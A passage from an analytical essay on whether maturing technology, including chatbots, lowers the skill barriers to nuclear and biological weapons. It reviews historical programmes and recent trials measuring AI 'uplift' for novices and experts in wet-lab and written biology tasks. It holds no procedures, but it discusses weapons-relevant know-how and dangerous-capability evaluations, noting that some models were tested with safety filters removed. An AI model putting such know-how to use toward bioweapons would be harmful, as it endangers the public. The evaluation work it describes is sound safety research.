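Kemp's evidence covers only enrichment, the first stage of a weapons programme. The later stages can add years, as they did in Britain. But the early nuclear states' first tests nearly always worked, so there is little sign that these stages regularly stop a competent state that already has fissile material.

Hymans's objection is more damaging, because Kemp partly agrees with it. Kemp told MIT News that one part is still hard: "States must know how to run a research and development program." He expects this requirement to stop only a small subset of future nuclear states. But if the governments most eager for the bomb are also among the worst at managing research, it could stop a large share of those that try. Kemp's case is therefore much stronger as a statement about what most countries could do than as a forecast of how the next few programmes will go.

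Kemp's argument is also about uranium. In the interview he mentions biological and chemical weapons only as proof that strong norms can discourage a weapon, and the record on that is mixed, since the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its programme. His technical argument depends on a fixed target. Industry improved until an old machine was within ordinary reach, and engineers can measure whether a copy works. Biological programmes rarely lacked equipment. Stepnogorsk had a plant, samples and thorough instructions, and still needed five years and the help of the original scientists. Nobody has found a biological counterpart to Kemp's fourteen countries.

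The selection problem also applies to biology. The countries with the strongest biological industries today have renounced biological weapons. None of the four state programmes that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compared shows how long weapons development would take in a well-governed country with a modern biotechnology industry, a clear aim and no need to intimidate its scientists.

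## Which difficulties shrink as technology matures?

Kemp's centrifuges became easier to build because ordinary industry became capable of making an old design. Tasks also become easier when someone builds the necessary skill into a machine, so that its users no longer need it. Dennis gives two civilian examples, one from biology and one from physics.

### Skill built into equipment

The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) copies a chosen piece of DNA many times over. At first, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Companies later standardised the procedure and sold machines for it, so a new user now needs only some training on the laboratory's own machine.

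A PCR machine automates only part of the procedure. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) describes an amateur group in Manchester that tried PCR on a home-made machine, an open-source kit and a university's commercial model. The members found that the hardest part was moving tiny samples by hand with a pipette, which the more experienced among them said had taken weeks to learn. Jordan and Lynch (1998), in *The dissemination, standardization and routinization of a molecular biological technique*, interviewed scientists, technicians and forensic staff, and found that even among professionals PCR was very dependable in some workplaces and "often problematic" in others. Their study covered roughly the first decade of PCR, and the machines have probably improved since.

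Cyclotrons were much less reliable. In the 1930s, the Berkeley staff sealed theirs with wax, which cracked, and they sometimes spent days looking for the leak. Berkeley Lab's *The Headmaster and His School*, a history of Lawrence's laboratory, reports that almost every cyclotron laboratory in 1939 had a direct tie to Berkeley. Frédéric Joliot tried to build a cyclotron in Paris on his own, got the magnet wrong and needed Berkeley's help. Japanese physicists who had visited Berkeley copied every detail, including the makeshift repairs, presumably because they could not tell which details mattered.

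Some of these difficulties disappeared within a few years. Rubber gaskets replaced the wax, and Robert Wilson's calculations explained much of the machine's behaviour. William Brobeck, a mechanical engineer, volunteered to help when he discovered that the physicists had never heard of preventive maintenance.

Manufacturers now sell compact cyclotrons to hospitals, which use them to make short-lived radioactive substances for medical scans. The IAEA's update to its 2002 directory put the number in operation at about 350, and a later IAEA publication lists more than 1,300 facilities, with the fastest growth in developing countries. A single technician usually runs the machine, according to Nuclear Medicine Europe (2020), an industry association.

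Manufacturers now have most of the skill. A hospital that runs a cyclotron could not build one and may not be able to repair it. Dennis notes that American physicists of the 1930s had commonly built amateur radios, which taught them to solder and to trace faults in a circuit. People who buy a finished machine learn neither skill. Libya had nobody to repair its broken laboratory instruments.

PCR machines and cyclotrons also had many legitimate customers. Companies could afford to spend years making them reliable because hospitals, police laboratories and universities would pay for the result. The parts of a weapons programme with no civilian use lack such a market, so equipment makers have little reason to simplify them.

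### Eight barriers

The table sorts the main barriers by how they respond when a technology spreads.

| Barrier | As technology spreads | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and calculation | Shrinks quickly | Good |
| Single laboratory techniques | Shrinks, but unevenly | Good for some techniques, but nobody knows why others resist |
| Adaptation to a new site | Shrinks where equipment is standard, less so for living material | Thin: a few Soviet transfers and student teams |
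| Scale-up | Shrinks for centrifuges, uncertain in biology | Fair for centrifuges, old and thin for biology |
| Integration of stages | Shrinks little | Fair, but hard to separate from bad management |
| Testing | Shrinks little, though a crude first weapon may need less of it | Mixed for nuclear weapons, thin for the rest |
| Controlled materials | Depends on governments, and can grow | Disputed |
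| Organisation under secrecy | Shrinks little, and may grow | Fair, but from a few badly governed states |

Of the things a weapons programme needs, facts spread fastest. In early 1934, Lawrence's staff read in *Nature* that Frédéric Joliot and Irène Joliot-Curie had made ordinary elements radioactive. The Berkeley cyclotron had been doing the same thing, more strongly, without anybody noticing. According to Berkeley Lab, the staff reproduced the French result within half an hour. They already had the machine and knew how to use it, so they lacked only the fact. A laboratory without a cyclotron would have gained much less from the article. Facts about the bomb have spread too, so people starting a new programme know that a bomb is possible, and the three physicists of the Nth Country Experiment designed a credible one from public sources.

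Individual techniques do not all become easier with age. *Could Terrorists Exploit Synthetic Biology?* (Tucker, 2011) lists several genetic engineering methods, then more than twenty years old, that undergraduates and even advanced high school students could use. Other methods had not become simpler. Ready-made kits did not always remove the need for skill, because scientists still had to make them work in a particular experiment.

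The sociologist Harry Collins offers a partial explanation by distinguishing three kinds of tacit knowledge. The first is knowledge that could be written down or filmed but hasn't been. The second is physical skill, such as a steady hand with a pipette, which takes practice unless a machine does the job. The third belongs to groups of people who are used to working together. Since 2006 the *Journal of Visualized Experiments* has published films of laboratory procedures. Tucker treats this as a sign that tacit knowledge was becoming more important, but it is equally a sign that some of this knowledge can be recorded and copied.

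At Stepnogorsk, adapting a procedure to the new site took three years, even with the designers' help. Students ran into a milder version of the problem in iGEM, an annual competition to build biological systems from a shared collection of standard genetic parts. According to Jefferson and colleagues, an observer of two teams in 2009 found that parts that worked in one laboratory often failed in another. Laboratories that buy the same equipment should become more alike, so this barrier has probably shrunk somewhat since the Soviet period, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

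The difficulty of scale-up may differ between nuclear and biological weapons. Kemp's history is reasonable evidence that many countries can now manufacture a basic centrifuge. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reports in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that the American and Soviet biological programmes both had contamination problems that they sometimes could not overcome. But both programmes ended decades ago, so their problems are weak evidence of what a country with a modern biotechnology industry would face.

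Standard parts do not remove the work of fitting the stages together. Synthetic biologists at a workshop that Jefferson and colleagues held in 2014 compared their field to aircraft manufacture, where engineers understand the parts very well but members of the public still cannot build an aircraft that flies. The comparison is fair for building, but people can misuse a finished machine with much less skill, as the hijackers of September 2001 did. However, an attacker cannot seize a finished biological weapon as easily as an airliner. The historical evidence on integration is less clear. The later nuclear projects that Hymans studied were slow despite better access to technology, but many of them also had worse governments.

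Computers have not made testing unnecessary. According to research cited by Dennis, 10% to 30% of American nuclear tests served to check the accuracy of the computer programs rather than to try out a particular weapon. Even with faster computers than Los Alamos had, a new nuclear state cannot buy those test results. However, the early nuclear states' first tests nearly always worked, so a crude first weapon may not need much testing. Published evidence on biological weapons is too sparse to support a firm judgement.

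Controls on materials depend on government policy, so this barrier can grow while the technology spreads. Montgomery notes that exporting states tightened their nuclear rules after discovering Iraq's secret programme, and again after Khan's network was exposed. If Kemp is right about centrifuges, though, tighter rules achieve less than they seem to.

Better equipment does not make frightened scientists more honest, and it may make a programme harder to hide. Amateur analysts have used commercial satellite images to find Chinese missile fields and North Korean launch sites. Satellites are less useful for detecting biological programmes, because their laboratories are harder to recognise. Skill can also disappear, as the uninvention argument predicts. Vogel's *Bioweapons proliferation* (2006) calls for ways to measure how the tacit knowledge of former Soviet weapons scientists erodes over time.

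### Five stages

Suppose a programme has five stages, each with an independent 50% chance of success. Its chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If new tools raise two of the stages to 90%, the chance becomes 0.9² × 0.5³, or about 10%. If they raise all five stages to 90%, it becomes 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

Both sides of the argument can use these figures. Even perfect tools for two stages would leave the programme with only one chance in eight of success, which supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's complaint that analysts judge a technology by its effect on a single stage. Tucker mentions similar reasoning by Michael Levi, who doubted that terrorists could build a nuclear device even from stolen material, because they would have to get every step right. On the other hand, if a hundred groups tried, raising the chance of success from 3% to 10% would mean about ten succeeded instead of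 three.

The percentages are invented, and real programmes do not get exactly one attempt at each stage. The next table changes the assumptions but keeps the average chance of passing each stage on the first attempt at 50%.

| Assumption | Chance of completing all five stages |
|---|---|
| One attempt at each stage | 3% |
| Up to two attempts at each stage | 24% |
| Up to three attempts at each stage | 51% |
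| Up to two attempts, and learning raises the second to 70% | 44% |
| Two attempts in all, because any failure sends the programme back to the start | 6% |
| Half of all programmes have a 90% chance at every stage, the other half 10% | 30% on average |

Allowing three attempts at each stage helps almost as much as tools that raise the chance of success at every stage to 90%. But repeated attempts require a stable workplace and plenty of time, as Tucker points out, and people working in hiding are unlikely to have either. A rich state can keep trying for years. Setbacks also do more damage in some programmes than in others. If contamination ruins a batch, for example, staff may have to repeat stages they had completed, which would put their chances closer to 6% than to 24%.

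In the last row, failures are linked because good or bad management affects every stage, so a programme that succeeds at one stage is likely to succeed at the next. The average chance of success is about ten times higher than with independent stages, but practically all the successes come from the well-run half. Tools that raised two stages to 90% would not help those programmes, which are already at 90%, and the badly run half would still have less than one chance in a thousand of succeeding. If real programmes resemble this row, a new tool for one or two stages matters much less than the original example suggests, unless it also helps with management.

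### Earlier predictions

De-skilling is the claim that new tools let less skilled people do what once took experts. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley traces such claims about biological weapons to the 1980s, with AI as the latest example. Similar claims about plant breeding are older. Tucker reports that between 1925 and 1955, agricultural interests promised that amateur gardeners could soon create new varieties with radium, X-rays and chemicals. The techniques produced new roses and orchids, but the predictions about amateurs did not come true. In 2007 the physicist Freeman Dyson predicted do-it-yourself genetic engineering kits for gardeners and biotechnology games for children as young as kindergartners.

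DNA synthesis, or making DNA to order, caused more alarm. In 2002, scientists at Stony Brook University recreated the polio virus from its published genetic sequence. Five years later, four specialists predicted in a report that within ten years it might be easier to synthesise almost any disease-causing virus than to obtain it another way. In *What rough beast?*, Mukunda, Oye and Mohr expected synthetic biology, which tries to make living things easier to engineer, to open such work to many more people. In a passage Tucker quotes, they call the field a "sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge".

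By 2014 progress looked slower. Jefferson and colleagues found that the price of gene-length DNA, after falling for years, had hardly changed since 2008. Professional laboratories were still struggling to make standard genetic parts work together. One iGEM student had planned to learn some laboratory work but gave up after the first few weeks because the project was too short to both learn the basics and apply them. The main organisation for amateur biologists had more than 2,000 members, but far fewer did experiments regularly, and those who did anything sophisticated were mostly trained biologists. Vogel, who interviewed the Stony Brook researchers, found that even their experiment had depended on craft skills that the published instructions did not convey.

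This evidence has limits. A price that stayed flat for six years is weak evidence about the twelve years that followed. Students and hobbyists with little time are a poor stand-in for a funded group with a fixed purpose. The 2007 forecast is also hard to score, because it only compared synthesis with other ways of obtaining a virus. It could come true for professional virologists but not for anyone else, and Tucker notes that it did not include beginners among the first to benefit.

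Both sides also had reasons to exaggerate. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* observes that leading synthetic biologists promoted de-skilling while security officials feared it. Scientists seeking money for a new field have good reason to say that it will soon make biology easy, and officials who believe them will worry more. Most of the sceptics study tacit knowledge professionally, and they rely heavily on one another's work.

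CRISPR, a method of editing genes, raised similar fears in the 2010s. In 2016 the American president's science advisers called for a new biodefence strategy that would cover it. In *Anticipating emerging biotechnology threats* (2018), Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that the method had unintended effects on other parts of the genome and that scientists had trouble replicating experiments. None of the attacks in START's database used an organism edited with CRISPR, but there were too few attempts to show much about how easy the method is to misuse. Scientists may also reduce the technical problems with more work.

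3D printers, which build objects layer by layer from a digital file, prompted predictions about nuclear weapons. In 2015 a *Washington Post* blog ran an article about home-made guns under the headline "Next it Will be Nuclear Weapons. Really." In 2017 the German parliament's technology office judged that ideas about the technology were often highly exaggerated. Printers were slow and had difficulty with large parts, people still had to do much of the work before and after printing, and engineers knew less about how printed parts would behave than about conventional ones.

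Montgomery adds that governments already control some of the necessary powders, so ordering them could reveal a secret programme. A plant of printed centrifuges would also give off as much heat as any other centrifuge plant. He expects countries that already have advanced nuclear weapons to benefit more than newcomers, and says there is no evidence that 3D printing has increased the risk of proliferation so far. His source for the last claim is a 2017 study, which is old for such a new technology.

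A barrier can shrink even if a technology spreads slowly at first. In 1939 hardly any laboratory had a working cyclotron without Berkeley's help, but the skill later spread. Similar progress in biology is easy to miss because researchers keep moving on to harder problems. When the J. Craig Venter Institute announced in 2010 that it had synthesised a bacterial genome of more than a million DNA units, its experts had needed new methods and lengthy trial and error at every stage. Repeating older work would take less skill than such advanced research, just as a country can build a 1960s centrifuge without matching the best modern one.

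Predictions that technology would become easier to use have been more accurate for single techniques than for whole projects. PCR and several other methods became routine, but predictions that amateurs would soon do everything themselves have repeatedly been premature. The cyclotron began as a leaking machine sealed with wax and took decades to become a product, so anyone who predicted this in 1935 would have seemed wrong for much of that time. One technician can now run a cyclotron, but building one still takes specialists.

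## Can AI stand in for laboratory experience?

PCR machines and cyclotrons became easier to use because manufacturers built skill into the equipment. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, might also reduce the need for skill by giving beginners the advice an experienced colleague would. Researchers disagree about how much of that colleague's knowledge a chatbot can pass on.

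In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper from the American think tank RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that a model can put much so-called tacit knowledge into words. They draw on the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work and built a bomb, and on past efforts to document how scientists produce contagious viruses. From these cases they list what a technical project needs to succeed, all of which a model could describe. They then questioned three models from 2024 about recreating a virus and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that those models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon, and that safety assessments treating tacit knowledge as a barrier give false comfort.

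The Norwegian is a weak example. We know about him because he succeeded, and nobody has counted the people who tried something similar and gave up. He was also doing chemistry, and Aum's record suggests that written instructions help more in chemistry than in biology. The questions given to the three models are more relevant to biology, but they test the quality of the advice, not whether a beginner could act on it.

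Ben Ouagrham-Gormley takes the opposite view in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She argues that instructions from an AI are still explicit knowledge, and that even perfect instructions do not give the reader laboratory skills or the judgement to adapt a procedure to local conditions. The instructions are also often imperfect, and she cites recent experiments in which AI-generated protocols and troubleshooting advice contained critical errors that a non-expert could not have spotted. Experts can judge the advice better, but they still have to test it in the laboratory.

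She also argues that analysts define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as laboratory tips that somebody could write down if asked. This definition leaves out the unconscious habits and shared team knowledge that she found in the state programmes. She objects, as she did with earlier technologies, that most assessments consider only the first stage of a programme.

The two sides are partly arguing about different tasks. Brent and McKelvey's test case is an early stage of a programme, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is mostly concerned with the whole programme. A beginner with a chatbot might learn to do that early stage and still be far from having a weapon. Her point about errors depends on how often the models make them, which can change within months, but her claim that correct instructions are not enough would hold for any model that only gives instructions.

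In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), Jonas Sandbrink expected AI to do little for bodily skill but thought it could help with undocumented tweaks to a procedure. He thought it could also help with "communal" knowledge, which comes from combining several fields, because a model can draw on all of them at once. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would reject this last claim, since she holds that communal knowledge exists only in a team that has worked together. Harry Collins seems closer to her view. In *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), he and Thorne argue that scientists judge which papers to take seriously partly by what they hear in small, closed groups of experts, and that language models cannot currently access those conversations.

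### A trial with 153 beginners

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether AI can stand in for laboratory experience. The test took place in a wet lab, where people handle living cells, chemicals and liquids. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on the 153 people recruited, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects. A statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other 76 had the internet without AI. The researchers wanted to measure uplift, which is how much better a person performs a task with AI than without it.

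The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody taught them to use it. For each task they received only a goal, and had to find a method themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the results did not know who had used AI. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block some biological questions, so refusals probably had little effect on the results.

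The trial used five tasks to represent the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure of success was completing all three core steps: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that cannot reproduce by itself. The success rates in the table come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary of the trial.

| Task | With AI and the internet | With the internet only |
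|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people with AI completed the core sequence, compared with five without it. That difference is too small to show whether AI helped or hindered them. The statistical range runs from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

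The clearest sign that AI helped came from cell culture, the growing of human cells. The AI group succeeded more often, finished about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059), even though the test checked only for an improvement, which made that threshold easier to reach. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 63% of those without, a significant difference (P = 0.025). But that comparison leaves out everyone who dropped out, which weakens the protection against bias that random assignment gives.

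Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the evidence from all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. If a fifth of beginners could do a task without AI, about 28% could do it with AI, with a range from 15% to 52%. This result makes a very large benefit unlikely, but they chose the analysis after the trial, when they knew that completion rates were low, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

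The AI group also made more partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps and found that a larger share of the AI group completed each step except the last step of the DNA task. These leads are not independent evidence, because people must complete the steps of a task in order, so a small early lead carries through to later steps. The researchers' statistical model accounts for this order and gives a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped. Most likely, AI helped more people start and get further, but did not help many more finish.

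### What the participants thought

Members of the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day and used the models more than any single website, but both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, the people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups found the work about equally frustrating, so the AI users were probably disappointed with the AI and not just with the laboratory.

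YouTube's popularity fits the theory of tacit knowledge fairly well, because a video can show things that are hard to convey in text, such as how somebody holds a flask or what healthy cells look like. It also fits Brent and McKelvey's view that outsiders can learn more than the theory allows, because viewers can learn from someone who is not in the room. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow human cells without a teacher. The researchers had expected this to be difficult, because mentors have traditionally taught scientists sterile technique and how to judge cells.

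AI failed most clearly at the task that seems to rely most on explicit knowledge. To assemble the DNA, participants had to analyse genetic sequences and choose the right pieces and materials, and the models often gave them wrong answers. The AI group requested materials sooner than the other group but was right about equally often. In cell culture, which depends more on manual skill and observation, the models could give usable instructions and seem to have helped. If beginners had lacked only hands-on skill, one would expect roughly the opposite pattern.

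In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans went back to the participants' transcripts with colleagues at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. They found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, similarly told the Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong" (*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*).

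This partly supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument that beginners would not recognise bad advice. But the trial did not really test her more basic claim, that good advice would not be enough, because many participants never had good advice to follow for the DNA task. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 recommend the correct materials and method, while those from mid-2025 got both wrong. If that holds in general, repeating the trial would test the tacit knowledge theory more fairly than the original did.

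Many of the people in this debate work together, as the historians of biological weapons do. SecureBio built one of the virology tests that first raised concern, and RAND published Brent and McKelvey's paper. Kathleen Vogel, whose work on Soviet scientists supports the opposite side, sat on the trial's advisory board. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the board. Hong and colleagues registered the trial's main measure in advance and kept the assessors blind, which protects the result from bias much better than any claim of neutrality would.

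### What the trial could not detect

The researchers planned the trial expecting 19% of people without AI and 40% of those with it to complete the core sequence, but the actual rates were about 6%. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at those rates, a trial of 153 people had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial therefore makes a huge effect on the core sequence unlikely but provides little evidence about a moderate one.

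Participants had to succeed at cell culture before attempting the virus task, so everyone who produced the virus had completed at least two of the three core tasks. If success at the DNA task had been unrelated to success with the virus, about 3% of the AI group and 2% of the internet group would have completed all three. The actual shares were about 5% and 7%. This is only nine people, but it suggests that the same few capable or persistent participants tended to succeed at everything. An average over 77 beginners may therefore be a poor guide to what one unusually capable or persistent person could do. The researchers also checked whether some types of people, such as those with more prior experience or stronger reasoning ability, benefited more from AI. They found none, though they could check this only for cell culture.

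The trial was easier than the real world in some ways and harder in others. Participants did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain supplies or avoid the police, and Hong and colleagues warn that the tasks were separate and never combined into one project. But participants had only eight weeks, could not study at home and could not ask anyone for help. They earned an hourly wage and a bonus for finishing, which probably motivated them less than fanaticism would, though it may have made them more patient.

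The results surprised most of the people who had tried to predict them. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked for forecasts from 77 people, including virologists, biosecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions.

| Median forecast of the share completing all core tasks | With AI | Without AI |
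|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| All forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, even for the people who had no AI. Like the Russian veteran who at first called an anthrax weapon easy to make, the virologists may have forgotten how much they once had to learn. But only 17 virologists took part, and the differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant.

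The forecasters changed their view of the danger only slightly. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, including laboratory accidents as well as attacks, fell from 0.3% before the results to 0.2% afterwards. Of the 65 people who answered the second survey, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it alone and nine raised it. That is a sensible response to one trial of beginners, because a person who can do the tasks still has to want to cause an outbreak and carry out the rest of the work.

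### Ten people at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier and much smaller trial at Los Alamos. The researchers recruited ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab and gave five of them ChatGPT o1, a model released in 2024. Everyone had three days to make ordinary laboratory bacteria produce a harmless protein, and those who failed could try once more.

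Three of the five people with AI completed the work on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After second attempts, the totals were four and three. A chemical test confirmed that the protein was present for three of the people with AI and two of those without. The final difference was therefore one person, and the researchers do not claim statistical significance. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap and certainly made the task easier than it would have been for someone working alone.

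The researchers' observations were more informative than the scores. In preliminary sessions, they used a version of ChatGPT with camera input and spoken answers, expecting beginners to find this more natural than text. People found it distracting and went back to reading. Its instructions also repeatedly included pressing a red button on machines that had none. The later text-based model did not seem to make this mistake, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

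The red button is a small example of a problem that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley regards as fundamental. A general description of a machine has to be adapted to the particular machine on the bench, and the model lacked information about that machine. The same kind of problem took years to overcome at Stepnogorsk. A better camera and a better model might well solve it for standard equipment, but would be less likely to solve it for a process that behaves differently in every building.

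### Better results on paper

Beginners with AI do much better on tasks that require no hands-on work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Ten participants with no scientific background answered written questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did longer computing tasks with or without AI.

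In the study by Zhang and colleagues, accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, a large improvement of roughly three and a half times. They describe the people with AI as 4.16 times as accurate (95% range 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores. The experts could use the internet but not AI, and had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

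AI gave no advantage on one of the eight problem sets, a long virology exercise. The organisers had given every participant the scientific paper containing the key information. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of what AI could have contributed, because nobody had to search for the right source. If so, a good part of AI's benefit on the other sets came from finding information quickly. However, the organisers had accidentally left out some of the exercise's instructions, and the models sometimes refused to help, so the comparison with the other sets is imperfect.

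SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, one of the tests that Zhang and colleagues used, has 322 questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment and what to do next. People usually learn to solve such problems by working in a lab. The table combines scores from Zhang and colleagues, the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), and the Hindustan Times article.

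| Who took the test | Average score |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | 5% |
| Virologists, on questions in their own areas | 22% |
| Novices with the models of mid-2025 | 28% |
| The leading model of early 2025, alone | 44% |
| The latest models in May 2026, alone | 55% to 61% |

The virologists' score is very low partly because the test gives credit only for picking out every true statement in a list, so an expert who knows most of the answer can still score nothing. The models are scored the same way, and they do better on this test than individual virologists. According to Hindustan Times, the latest models match teams of leading specialists.

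OpenAI has tried to test tacit knowledge more directly with written questions. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a set of unpublished multiple-choice questions, written with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Some of the answers can be found only by tracking down the scientists involved, and others are known only to people who have tried the procedure. All the models tested scored above 63%, the threshold for the top fifth of the experts with doctorates, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%.

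This is good evidence for Brent and McKelvey's claim that models contain a great deal of knowledge that is missing from the textbooks. But a multiple-choice test can include only answers that someone has put into words, so the score cannot measure the knowledge that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks matters most, which people have but cannot state.

### Where the advantage goes

The beginners in Zhang's and Hong's studies used many of the same models, so progress in AI between the two studies cannot explain the different results. The tasks and the people differed too much to compare the sizes of the effects exactly, as Chan and colleagues warn about studies of this kind. Still, there is a real gap between an improvement of several times on paper and an uncertain 1.4 times in the laboratory.

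Beginners lose part of the advantage before they enter a laboratory. On many of Zhang's tests, the models did better alone than when a beginner used them. On a molecular biology test, for example, the best model scored 49% and the people using AI scored 25%. About half of these people said they were unsure when different models disagreed, and many presumably chose the wrong answer. In the laboratory trial, two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although the models could interpret images. Heavier users of AI in that trial were not clearly more successful, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out either a benefit or some harm.

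Another part probably disappears because the expert who wrote the question has already decided what the problem is, described it in the right terms and left out what doesn't matter. A beginner looking at a cloudy flask has to notice that something is wrong before asking about it. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, makes a similar criticism of existing tests. They use charts and images that scientists had selected for publication, which may lack the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work, with its failed experiments and conflicting observations. OpenAI has built 100 tasks from raw data to replace them. These will test interpretation better, but they still won't test manual skill.

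The remaining obstacle may be bodily skill, as Sandbrink predicted, or a shortage of time. The trial cannot distinguish between the two, because someone who needs ten weeks to learn a technique counts as a failure after eight. Hong and colleagues think longer trials may be necessary. A lack of tacit knowledge delayed the early nuclear programmes but did not stop them, and it could well have the same effect here.

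Working scientists also seem to find AI more useful for desk work than for lab work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps less in the laboratory. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* cites a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders, in which 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory paperwork and 1% in the wet lab. The answers add up to less than 100%, so each person may have named only one area. If so, the 1% does not mean that everyone else found AI useless in the wet lab.

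### People who already have the skill

A trained biologist is better than a beginner at asking a chatbot questions, noticing absurd answers and carrying out good advice. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument about errors implies that experts should gain more from AI than novices, although she thinks they would still need to do a lot of experimenting. Chan and colleagues expect people with some university training in biology to benefit more than complete beginners, and experts to gain mainly speed and breadth, since they already have the basic competence.

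AI developers have tested this only with written tasks. In 2024 OpenAI gave 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students written tasks related to biological threats, some with access to GPT-4 and some without. Those with GPT-4 scored higher on accuracy, by 0.88 points out of ten among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. A RAND exercise with earlier models found no significant difference between attack plans written with AI and those written without it.

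Later models gave trained people more help. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the safety report it published with the model in 2025, describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates planned a virology task. Those with the model scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet. In a similar trial of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, experts with the model scored 0.64 out of 1, against 0.37 for those without it, and this difference was significant, but the graders judged none of the plans fully workable.

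Companies that test their own products have a reason to find danger, because it makes a model look impressive, and a reason to find none, because that makes the model easier to release. Their trials also tend to be small. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier ones with only eight to ten participants. The larger problem is that a panel of experts graded only a written plan. A plan can look credible and still fail, as the plans for Livermore's first two devices did. A panel can also be too harsh, since a competent biologist might find and correct a flaw as soon as the work began.

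As of mid-2026, no published trial seems to have compared trained biologists working with and without AI in a wet lab. The closest evidence may come from CRISPR-GPT, an AI system that plans gene-editing experiments. Chan and colleagues report that junior researchers used it successfully in real experiments. This shows that people with some training can turn AI advice into results, but without a comparison group, it is unclear how they would have done with a textbook and a helpful colleague.

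This gap matters because the anthrax letters suggest that trained people are the more serious concern. Endo, Aum's virologist, had more training than the novices Active Site recruited but was not an expert in bacteria, and nobody has tested how much AI helps people with that kind of background.

Luca Righetti, another of the trial's senior authors, writes in an essay for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that trials of experts are harder to run because experts are harder to recruit than students, success is harder to define when the work is new, and the research needs stricter oversight. He thinks researchers should start piloting these trials now. The trial of beginners cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and he considers the shortage of people who can organise such a study a bigger obstacle than the money.

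Rapid AI development makes the problem worse. Four new leading models came out while the beginners were in the laboratory, and many users had already replaced the tested models by the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026. Righetti therefore proposes running such trials about every six months and using written tests to assess models released between them.

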